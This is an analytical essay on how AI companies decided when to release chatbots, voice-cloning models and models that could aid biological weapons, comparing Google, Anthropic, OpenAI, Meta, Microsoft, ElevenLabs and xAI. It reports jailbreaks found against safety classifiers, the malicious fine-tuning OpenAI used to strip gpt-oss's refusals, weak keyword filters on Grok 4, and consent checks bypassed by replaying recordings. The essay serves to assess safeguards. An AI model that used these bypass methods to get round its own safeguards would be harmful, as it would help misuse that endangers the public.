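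It is less clear whether Google had waited out of caution, because it had other good reasons to wait. Advertising, most of it tied to search, brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people have little reason to click on an advertisement when a chatbot answers their question directly. Errors would also damage a brand that Google had spent decades building. In the slides, Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks, all of which could lead to lawsuits. Bard's poor quality was another reason for delay, but an improvement in quality cannot explain the launch, since testers were still finding serious faults shortly before it. Cost seems to have mattered less, because Google continued with the new products in the same month that its parent company, Alphabet, announced about 12,000 job cuts.

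As with GPT-3's weights, waiting was both cautious and in the company's interest, until ChatGPT threatened Google's search business. Google then released a chatbot to the public in less than four months. It already had LaMDA, so a lack of technology had not been holding it back.

By the end of September 2022 anyone could use DALL-E 2 or Stable Diffusion, so releasing one more image generator added little risk. Google nevertheless kept its own generator, Imagen, to its AI Test Kitchen app, where users could make only a few kinds of picture, such as imaginary cities. Reporters found Google assigning employees to build image products and planning an "Image Generation Studio" for May 2023 only after ChatGPT launched. If Google had based its decisions on the added risk, it should have made this push in the autumn. It acted when its search business was in danger, which suggests that revenue mattered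 more. This evidence isn't conclusive, because ChatGPT launched only two months after DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were both open to anyone, and Google may already have been preparing some of the image products.

Google's quick reversal does not prove that its earlier caution was a pretence. Google could sincerely have believed in November that a chatbot was too risky, and in February that one more would do little harm because millions of people were already using ChatGPT. But this change of belief does not fully explain why Google planned to accept more risk and hold some products to a lower standard. A company that expects less harm can keep its old standards and find that its product now meets them.

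### Anthropic's unreleased Claude

Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded in 2021, also had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. In its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, it disclosed that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. It did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating the most advanced ones. It had since begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed.

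This reason for waiting depends on what others have released. It implies that Anthropic should hold Claude back while Claude is more capable than any public model, and may release it once a competitor catches up, which is what happened. Anthropic reversed course in March 2023 about as quickly as Google did, but this fit its stated policy, while Google had to relax its own standards. However, Anthropic published its explanation only when it was releasing the model, so it may have followed this policy all along, or it may have followed the market and then described that in respectable terms.

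People who had talked with Anthropic's leaders provide some earlier evidence. The essayist Gwern recalled talking with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Gwern got the impression that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but release only its second-best models to the public and catch up only after someone else had advanced. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, reportedly believed that the company had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier.

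If Gwern's memory is accurate, Anthropic had its policy before ChatGPT and did not invent it to justify the release. But Gwern wrote the account down well after the conversation, when the subject had become controversial. Some Anthropic employees disputed that there had ever been a commitment. According to one questioner, they said it might have been a strategic priority a couple of years earlier, something the company was generally trying to do, but not an explicit policy. Amodei may have been unclear, listeners may have mistaken a description of current plans for a promise, or the company may have changed its mind. Critics also suspect that Amodei was deliberately vague to reassure people whose support Anthropic needed. The recollections are not enough to establish which of these explanations is right.

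Anthropic's other reasons for waiting are harder to document than Google's. Anthropic had no search business or famous brand to protect. Running a public chatbot takes a lot of computing, which a young company may not have had to spare. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the Claude of 2022 was good enough to succeed as a product, because Anthropic withheld it, as Google withheld Imagen. Anthropic lost a lot by waiting, because ChatGPT became the chatbot that everyone knew. But the wait is evidence of caution only to the extent that Anthropic expected to lose by it, and hardly anyone foresaw in the summer of 2022 how popular a chatbot would be.

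In April 2023, soon after the release, TechCrunch reported on an investor presentation in which Anthropic proposed to spend a billion dollars over 18 months building a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI of the day. This plan is consistent with Gwern's recollection that Anthropic could train such a model as long as it did not release it first. But it made that arrangement harder to sustain, because investors who pay for the best model will usually want the company to sell it.

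For about a year, Anthropic's releases matched the supposed policy. Gwern considered Claude 2, released in July 2023, substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then, in March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it outperformed its competitors on most common tests. People who had understood the policy as a promise concluded that Anthropic had broken it, while others saw a change of strategy. A written rule from 2022 might have settled the argument, but Anthropic did not publish its first safety framework until September 2023.

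## Voice cloning: large laboratories withheld what a start-up sold

Google and Anthropic kept their chatbots from the public until ChatGPT appeared, then released them within four months. By contrast, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each built a model that could copy a person's voice from a few seconds of speech, and each withheld it even though a start-up, ElevenLabs, was already selling voice cloning to the public. In October 2026, almost four years after ElevenLabs opened its service, OpenAI still offered cloning only to selected customers.

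The three companies kept withholding voice cloning after a rival launched it, so their restraint looks like better evidence of caution than the chatbot releases. How much better depends on what they gave up by withholding it.

### How little speech a clone needs

A voice-cloning model takes a recording of a person and a text, and produces speech that sounds like the person reading the text aloud. OpenAI trained its model, Voice Engine, on recordings paired with transcripts, and it learned which sounds different speakers would probably make for the same words. To copy a new voice, a user supplies 15 seconds of speech and its transcript. The model produces new speech in that voice by diffusion, a process that image generators also use. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model doesn't need retraining for each speaker.

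Meta trained its model, Voicebox, on more than 50,000 hours of audiobooks in six languages. Voicebox learned to reconstruct a missing stretch of speech from a transcript and the sound on either side of the gap. A model that can do this can also continue a two-second sample with new words in the same voice.

| Model or service | Speech needed | First release decision |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, January 2023 | A few minutes | Public beta |
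| Meta's Voicebox, June 2023 | 2 seconds | Paper and samples only |
| OpenAI's Voice Engine, previewed March 2024 | 15 seconds | Preset voices for everyone, cloning for a few partners |
| Microsoft's VALL-E 2, 2024 | 3 seconds | Paper and samples only |

These sample lengths are only roughly comparable, because a longer sample gives a better copy and each company decided for itself how good a copy had to be. The Decoder found that VALL-E 2 sounded better with ten seconds of audio than with three.

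### Three models kept back

Meta withheld Voicebox's weights and code "because of the potential risks of misuse" (Meta, *Introducing Voicebox*, 2023). The Independent noted that Meta named no specific harms. Meta published its method, as Google had with Imagen, and also published the design of a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech. The Stack contrasted the decision to withhold the weights and code with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI and with Meta's release of its LLaMA language models under a research licence in February 2023.

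Microsoft's researchers were more specific about VALL-E 2, warning that people could use it to fool systems that identify callers by voice, or to impersonate a particular speaker. They wrote that any real-world use should include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a detector for synthetic speech. On two standard collections of recordings, the model scored better than the speakers' own recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* describes VALL-E 2 as purely a research project, with no plans for a product or public access.

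OpenAI's decision was more complicated, because it sold cloned voices but did not let customers choose whose voices to clone. It developed its model, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and began using it for ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023. That November, it offered developers six preset voices through its API, each made from a 15-second recording of a professional actor.

Late in 2023 OpenAI let a few partners clone voices, and in March 2024 it announced this preview. Doctors at the Lifespan health system used an old video from a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. Partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent, tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and prevent individual users from creating voices. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) also sets two conditions for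 any broad release: a check that the original speaker is knowingly taking part, and a list of prominent people whose voices the system refuses to copy. The company mentioned the coming American election and urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers.

Fortune (2024) pointed out that start-ups were already selling voice cloning. It also reported that OpenAI had applied to trademark the name Voice Engine just over a week earlier, which suggests that the company had a product in mind. A year later, BGR found that the cloning tool was still unreleased. Meanwhile, OpenAI had also kept voice cloning out of a newer model, GPT-4o, by restricting its speech to preset voices.

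### ElevenLabs' open beta

The former Google and Palantir employees who founded ElevenLabs intended its software for dubbing films, audiobooks and games. The company opened its beta in January 2023. According to Fortune (2023), users could upload a few minutes of anyone's speech and type whatever they wanted the voice to say. Vice reported that, within weeks, members of the internet forum 4chan appeared to have used it to generate racist and other abusive speech in the voices of the actress Emma Watson and the podcaster Joe Rogan.

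ElevenLabs acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases" and published three possible responses, which International Business Times quotes. It could ask for payment details or full identification, require a sample of the speaker reading a text chosen by the company, or end self-service cloning and check every request by hand. Futurism judged the last option the safest and the least lucrative. ElevenLabs decided to stop free users from cloning voices, release a detector for AI-generated audio and ban accounts reported for harmful content, according to IT World Canada.

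A year later, in January 2024, these checks failed to prevent the best-known misuse of a cloned voice. Just before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. The security company Pindrop traced the audio to ElevenLabs, which suspended the account responsible. Fortune (2024) noted that cloning already required a credit card, which can help investigators find a user afterwards but does not show that the speaker agreed to be cloned.

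The government punished those who made and carried the call, not the company whose software produced the voice. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million, according to Perkins Coie. The phone company that transmitted it agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). The commission also made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in February 2024.

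### What the sellers check

Consumer Reports, an American non-profit organisation that tests products, examined six voice-cloning services in March 2025. Its researchers tried to clone a colleague's voice from publicly available audio and succeeded easily with four: ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. Brookman (2025) testified to the United States Senate, in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, that these four had no technical check on consent. Customers only had to tick a box confirming their right to use the voice, or make a similar declaration.

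The other two services made cloning harder. Resemble AI required a live recording, but the researchers got round this by playing a recording from a computer, according to NBC Miami. Descript required the speaker to read a specific consent statement, which is difficult to fake without another cloning tool, so it was better than ElevenLabs at preventing unauthorised clones. However, it opened accounts for anyone with a name or an email address. ElevenLabs required a payment card, which left it better placed to find out who had made a clone.

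Consumer Reports chose the six companies to represent a range of practices, so its result does not mean that two-thirds of the market lacked consent checks. Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* adds that the study relied partly on companies' own accounts, and that some companies did not respond.

Speechify, one of the four, had added a check by 2026, but it barely worked. In July the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, published a test of it by law students at the University of California, Los Angeles. Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read but did not compare the recording with the script, and a user could upload an existing file instead. The students cloned Biden's voice from a speech and had it repeat the New Hampshire message. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026) argues for legal action against the company, so it is not a neutral assessment, but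 anyone with an account could repeat these tests.

The consent statement, which customers read aloud, is the most revealing of these checks. ElevenLabs had proposed something like it in January 2023, and Descript showed that a company selling the same service could require it, yet two years later Consumer Reports found that ElevenLabs still asked only for a declaration. This is better evidence of ElevenLabs' priorities than its decision to sell cloning. A start-up built on synthetic voices could hardly have stopped selling them, but it could have required the statement if it had accepted a less convenient service and some lost sales.

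### How much fraud comes from cloned voices

Nobody has a good figure for losses from voice cloning. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to Federal Trade Commission data cited by the Consumer Federation of America. Reported losses to people posing as government officials rose from $394 million in 2023 to almost $798 million in 2025. But these totals include losses to scams that used email, text messages or the caller's own voice. Cheap voice cloning also spread during the same years as cheap text generation, which is useful to criminals too. Brookman cites an experiment in which free AI services cut the cost of a personalised phishing message from $4.60 to 12 cents.

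Victims' accounts are better evidence of how the fraud works than of how common it is. A Consumer Reports member in Massachusetts with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence believed a caller who sounded very much like their nephew and knew family details. A grandparent in New York went to the bank to withdraw $5,000 and did not believe the teller who called it a scam. Some of these callers may have been good mimics who used no cloning, since a frightened relative on a poor line can't tell the difference.

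Criminals also had such tools before any of these four systems existed. In 2019 the managing director of a British energy company wired about $240,000 to Hungary after a call from what sounded like his boss. Investigators reportedly attributed the theft to voice-mimicking software. The tools have since become faster and better. In Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), Pindrop's product chief, Rahul Sood, said that the believability of the voice had "fundamentally changed".

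### Cloning in late 2026

OpenAI has widened access gradually. In December 2025 it announced broader access to what it now called Custom Voices, but Salama (2025) wrote in *Updates for developers building with voice* that access was still limited to eligible customers for safety. The same limit applied in October 2026. A customer must apply through the sales team and submit two recordings of the speaker, one reading a fixed sentence of consent and the other a voice sample. An organisation can create at most 20 voices this way. But every API customer can have a voice made from a written description, such as "a calm, reassuring adult voice", as long as it doesn't ask for a named person, which OpenAI forbids.

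These terms include the consent check that OpenAI had called for in 2024. This fits better with OpenAI waiting for safeguards than with it following rivals, since self-service cloning was on sale throughout.

Microsoft had no plans to turn VALL-E 2 into a product, but by 2026 it was selling voice cloning with other models. One of these, MAI-Voice-2, can copy a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of speech (*Introducing MAI-Voice-2*, 2026). In the company's listening test, 45.5% of responses favoured the generated speech and 44% the human recording. Customers must apply for access and upload the speaker's recorded consent (*MAI-Voice-2 Model Card*, 2026). Microsoft's claim that this makes unlicensed cloning impossible is too strong, because a fraudster could try to forge the consent with another cloning tool.

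Meta does not appear to have released Voicebox. xAI has gone furthest of the large developers in releasing voice cloning. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, updated in October 2026, a customer can clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes, create up to 30 voices free and use them at once. The service is available only in the United States, and not in Illinois, perhaps because of that state's strict law on biometric data.

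Open weights have made all these terms easier to avoid. On 25 August 2025 Microsoft published VibeVoice, a speech model that could generate up to 90 minutes of conversation among four speakers. Eleven days later it removed the code because it had found people using the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025)). In August 2026 Hugging Face still hosted a copy of the larger version, with instructions for cloning a voice from a reference clip (Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf*). When Microsoft published a smaller speech model in December 2025, it supplied fixed voices that users could not easily replace, and gave the risk of deepfakes as one reason.

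A company that hosts its model can withdraw it. OpenAI will shut down tts-1, the model in its first text-to-speech API, on 6 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The OpenAI TTS Shutdown Is January 6* (2026). The technology writer Jason Snell, who relied on its older voices, complained in *OpenAI silences familiar voices* (2026) that the announcement had caused him "a great deal of work".

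### What the restraint cost, and whether it helped

Meta gave up little by withholding Voicebox. It had no voice-cloning business, and it still got the scientific credit because it published the paper. Releasing the weights would have earned it goodwill among developers but risked blame for the first scandal. A careless company might well have made the same choice, so withholding the model is weak evidence that Meta was careful.

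OpenAI gave up more, but less than "withheld" suggests. The preset voices were enough for ChatGPT and for many developers, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI was competing with ElevenLabs for business customers in 2025. OpenAI mostly turned away customers who wanted a particular voice. Large companies that want a voice for their brand can go through the sales team, while the individuals and small firms who can't are worth less to OpenAI and are harder to check. A famous company also has more to lose from a scandal than a start-up does, as Google had argued about chatbots. Still, OpenAI kept its limits for years while competitors took the remaining customers, and it extended those limits to newer models. This is modest evidence of caution, though stronger than a single announcement would be.

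Microsoft's decisions don't fit easily with a single company-wide attitude to risk. Its researchers declined to release VALL-E 2 in 2024, but the next year the company published the weights of another model that could clone voices. Different teams may have reached different judgments, or the company may have changed its mind about what was already available. Meta also withheld a speech model in the same year it shared LLaMA. If each company's decisions came mainly from its safety culture, they should vary less from one model to the next.

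Withholding the models probably reduced harm most in early 2023, when Voice Engine needed only 15 seconds of speech and ElevenLabs asked for a few minutes. Minutes of clear speech are easy to find for a celebrity, but a private person may have only a short clip on social media, and scammers who call grandparents imitate private people. The benefit did not last, because by July 2026 Speechify accepted clips as short as five seconds, and a criminal whom OpenAI or Microsoft turned away could use it or download VibeVoice.

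Stricter rules at companies that sell voice cloning would have protected more people than another laboratory's refusal to sell it, at least until good open models appeared. Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, acknowledged to The Register that open-source software complicates the case for such rules (Claburn). But most people who want a cloned voice will use the easiest service, and a consent check there would stop some fraudsters who lack the skill to run a model themselves.

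## Help with biological weapons, 2025–2026: similar warnings, different thresholds and safeguards

AI companies disagreed much less about whether to sell models that might help someone make a biological weapon than about whether to sell voice cloning. Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each concluded that they could not rule out such help from their newest model, and released it with extra safeguards. In the same months, xAI released a model of similar general ability without publishing any safety tests, while OpenAI and several Chinese companies published the weights of models that did only slightly worse on biology tests. The companies differed mainly in how good their safeguards were, how much they disclosed, and whether they published the weights.

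### How companies measure biological uplift

The most direct test of uplift is a controlled trial. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other groups also had a Claude model, with its safeguards removed so that refusals would not mask its capabilities. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, and Anthropic calculated uplift as the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. Anthropic estimated from its analysis of possible attacks that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

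In expert red-teaming, biosecurity specialists question the model as an attacker might and judge how much its answers would help. Question sets are a cheaper way to test a model. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test from the non-profit SecureBio, asks about practical problems in virology, often with a picture. Experts average 22.1% on the version Anthropic uses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed that score by early 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 57.4% in 2026.

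A model that scores higher than experts on such questions may still be of little use to an amateur, who also needs materials, persistence and skill with laboratory equipment. Specialists disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill would hold an amateur back. Anthropic uses a probabilistic model to estimate real-world risk from test scores, but admits that it isn't sure how the scores translate into risk.

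Trials come closer to answering the real question, but they are small and their results shift easily. In the Opus 4 trial, the control group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53. If the control group had averaged 22%, the same 63% would have meant an uplift of almost 2.9, above the acceptable limit. An uplift of 5 was impossible, since a perfect score would have been only four times the control group's. Results also depend on grading. Anthropic first measured an uplift of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but this fell to 1.53 under Deloitte's revised marking scheme.

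The thresholds leave room for judgment. In the table, CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for its grades of protection.

| Threshold in 2025 | A model crosses it if it can | First model released with these precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use CBRN weapons | Claude Opus 4, May: Anthropic could not rule it out |
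| OpenAI's "High" | give novices meaningful help, beyond what they would otherwise have, in creating known threats | ChatGPT agent, July: no definitive evidence, rated "High" as a precaution |
| Google's CBRN Uplift Level 1 | significantly assist an attacker with few resources, and so substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August: early warning reached, final finding left open |

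None of these definitions contains a number. When its tests point both ways, a company has to decide which mistake it would rather make.

### The warning before Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned chief executive Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create biological weapons if it was released without the right safeguards, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. The release was days away, rivals were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

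The testing team was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, so it worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. Its members offered to stay up all night and finish within 72 hours. Amodei recalls telling them that they would not do a good job that way and should test the model more rigorously. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it a little late, a delay that Amodei called "painful".

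Anthropic reported the trial's results in the model's system card, a document covering its abilities, tests and safeguards. Outside participants averaged 24% without the model and 50% with it, while Anthropic employees went from 27% to 57%. One employee scored 91%. Every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail, and Anthropic judged the model far enough below the ASL-3 threshold not to need that level's protections. But it saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need them, and sped up work on misuse classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers.

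This episode resembles the delayed start-up the nuclear safety advisers asked about. Staff raised an objection, and the chief executive gave them more time than they had asked for. Before Bard's launch, by contrast, Google's governance lead overruled a risk evaluation. But much of the account of Anthropic's delay comes from Amodei, and the delay was short. The test results were also what the company wanted, so nobody outside Anthropic knows what it would have done if they had been worse.

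### Three precautionary releases

Anthropic had its new safeguards ready by May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun preparing them because it expected a later model to need them, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

The results for Claude Opus 4 were mixed. It scored 83% and 72% on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic treated anything above 80% as a sign of ASL-3 ability. It answered 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons better than experts did, one fewer than its predecessor, and failed a test of getting past DNA suppliers' checks on orders. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied ASL-3 protections. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky but wanted to "bias towards caution" (*New Claude Model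 Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, had an uplift of 1.70, which Anthropic considered below the threshold.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes classifiers that check requests and answers in real time. They are meant to stop anyone from extracting long chains of weapons-related help with a universal jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to answer most of the questions in a field that it should refuse. They do not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers, a form of tiered access. Other systems search for jailbreaks afterwards, and outsiders can earn rewards for reporting them. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights. One limits how fast data can leave its secure systems, so that copying such a large file would take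 long enough for staff to notice.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. It was the first product OpenAI rated "High" for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* says the company had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help novices. But OpenAI's earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of the rating, and the company reasoned that increases that look minor individually can together push a model over the threshold.

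OpenAI ran its own trial with novices. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took two 60-minute quizzes about producing dangerous biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one without. On the first subject, they averaged 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the second, they averaged 36.9% with it and 37.8% without. The trial could reliably detect only a large effect, so a small one is still possible. The result also can't be compared with Anthropic's, because OpenAI left the safeguards on while Anthropic tested its model without them.

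OpenAI trained its model to refuse dangerous requests and added two automated checks. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation is about biology, and if it is, a second model reasons about the answer and determines whether the user may see it. The classifier caught 96% of biology-related material. On a deliberately hard set of examples, the second model caught about 84% of the dangerous ones, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI believes an attacker would need help over weeks or months, which would give it time to notice and ban the account. To test this, it fed two days of its own testers' conversations into the system, and its staff banned all the testers. OpenAI also planned a less restricted version for vetted users in biodefence and the life sciences.

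Outside testers found weaknesses before the launch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, identified seven universal jailbreaks, all of which OpenAI said it had fixed. The research group FAR.AI found three partial jailbreaks and warned that the safeguards relied heavily on a single kind of monitoring, but still judged the agent more resistant than comparable models. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the precautionary rating and the disclosure. A more critical review, *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, pointed out that OpenAI was for the first time calling a system safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous abilities. This change makes the monitors' failure rates more important than the scores on biology tests.

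Google's finding followed on 1 August. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model often answered experts' questions in more detail than its predecessors, and that its knowledge of some stages of some attacks was enough to trigger an early warning. Further study was needed to determine whether it had crossed the threshold itself. Meanwhile, Google added filters, monitoring and account bans, and relied on an "internal safety case" that these measures dealt with the risks. To prevent misuse, it withheld details of the attacks it had considered. This is a fair reason for secrecy, but outsiders could check much less than they could with OpenAI.

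Even these three companies did not follow a common disclosure standard. *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, listed a trial with human participants only at Anthropic. OpenAI published its quiz results later that month. Fortune (2025) had reported in April that Google still had no model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and that OpenAI had published the one for its Deep Research product weeks late.

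### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, about a week before ChatGPT agent came out. It was not an obviously weaker model. In Google's own comparison, Grok 4 scored 25.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and OpenAI's o3 scored 20.3%. A general test of this kind doesn't measure help with weapons, but it gave xAI good reason to check.

xAI published no system card at the launch, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, noted, although Musk had long warned of the dangers of AI. On 10 and 11 July an independent user tested the model and concluded that it had no meaningful safeguards. The resulting post, *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), gained a note on 15 July that xAI had added simple keyword filters for some topics, apparently including chemistry and biology, and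 that none of the methods in the post had stopped working. Researchers at rival companies also objected in public. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the launch "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who complained that even the Chinese company DeepSeek published such documents.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the launch. Google and OpenAI had been late with documents too, so the missing card does not set xAI apart. The weak filters do, if the user's test was accurate. xAI may have run biological tests without publishing them, and a newcomer has more to gain from speed than an established company. But it added filters within a week of the launch, so at least a basic version can't have been very expensive. Leaving them out is therefore evidence of xAI's priorities, as the missing consent statement was for ElevenLabs.

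xAI improved its safeguards over the following year. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, describes a basic refusal policy with extra emphasis on CBRN and cyber weapons, and xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), from November, a "new and more robust" filter on requests. By April 2026 this filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Direct requests are the easy part. In ordinary chat, jailbreaks succeeded at most 2% of the time, but the model went along with 30% of the cases in a test of harmful multi-step tasks, which covers much more than biology.

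An outside assessment of a later model was more favourable. *Analyzing Grok 4.6 safeguards*, by the biology software company LatchBio, found that Grok 4.6 distinguished routine from deliberately harmful viral engineering tasks more reliably than the other models tested. If the result holds up, xAI went from poor safeguards at launch to good ones in little more than a year. In that case, either its safety culture has improved and judgments based on July 2025 are out of date, or the culture stayed the same and criticism from customers and rivals led xAI to improve its safeguards.

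### gpt-oss and the Chinese open models

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The monitors and bans that protect ChatGPT agent don't work for open weights, so OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make gpt-oss.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the method, which they call malicious fine-tuning, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the larger model further, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero without reducing its abilities. Then they trained it on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser well, because browsing had raised earlier models'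 scores on such tests.

OpenAI had rated o3 below "High". The altered model did worse than o3 on every internal biology test except one, where it scored a point higher. It did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. It fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

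OpenAI removed about half of the material in several biology-related datasets before training gpt-oss, but the model was no worse at biology than a comparable model trained on the full datasets. Filtering on this scale did not make the weights safer to publish, which is relevant to all open releases.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3, three Chinese models whose weights anyone could already download. On most tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was generally the most capable, though on several tests only slightly. OpenAI did not give the Chinese models the same malicious training, so the comparison underestimated how dangerous an attacker could make them. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already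 available but would not significantly advance it.

No other developer in this group had published so thorough a test of its own open model's worst case, and the test took OpenAI a good deal of expert work. Its conclusion is less reassuring, because only weeks earlier OpenAI had described its existing models as on the cusp of "High", and SecureBio had found ChatGPT agent roughly level with o3 except on tasks that depend on searching many sources. OpenAI therefore protected a model slightly above the threshold with monitors, bans and rewards for reporting jailbreaks, but released one slightly below it with no lasting protection. Any threshold produces a jump like this somewhere, but because nobody can recall published weights, a larger safety margin would have made sense for them than for a hosted product.

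The comparison with Chinese models has the same weakness as OpenAI's case for releasing the full GPT-2, because releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. OpenAI had recognised this when it rated ChatGPT agent.

The Chinese developers disclosed less. The Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for DeepSeek or Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, and its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave both failing grades. The institute warned against reading too much into the grades. It scores self-governance and information sharing, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and Chinese companies already worked under regulations on advanced AI that had no counterpart in the United States or Britain. The low grades may partly reflect where a company is based. They also matter less for a decision about releasing weights than for one about a hosted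 service, since users who have the weights can train the refusals away.

### Stronger models, similar terms

By 2026 the test results were more worrying, but the leading companies still released their models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5*, the company had rated that model "High" in August 2025, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence. Google continued to publish reports under its safety framework, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*. The fullest set of biological results is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview.

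After rewriting its framework in February 2026, Anthropic used two thresholds. A model has CB-1 ability if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It has CB-2 ability if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as teams with expert backing, make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

In one trial, biologists with doctorates but no experience of weapons work had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Graders looked for 18 kinds of error, any of which would make the procedure fail. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for those using its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set the threshold for a notable ability at fewer than 1.8 errors, and the best protocol contained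 two. The results are noisy. Participants using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those using Opus 4.6, perhaps because they could spread their hours over four days instead of three.

The experts were more impressed. More than a dozen of them tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help and rated its usefulness from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and met Anthropic's threshold for a sign of CB-1 ability. Two biologists gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. The experts found it very good at summarising research from several fields at once, but also overconfident, prone to overcomplicated plans and slow to challenge bad ideas.

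One test result met its threshold and another did not. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed CB-1, and applied its classifiers as if the model had. It judged the remaining risk of a catastrophe from known weapons to be "very low but not negligible".

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not meet the CB-2 threshold. It conceded that on a very literal reading the model, like many others, already gave "significant help" to such groups by making them more productive in general, but said this was not the danger it had meant and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic is likely right about the danger, but when a company reinterprets its own threshold after a model has arguably reached it, outsiders have to trust that it is acting in good faith.

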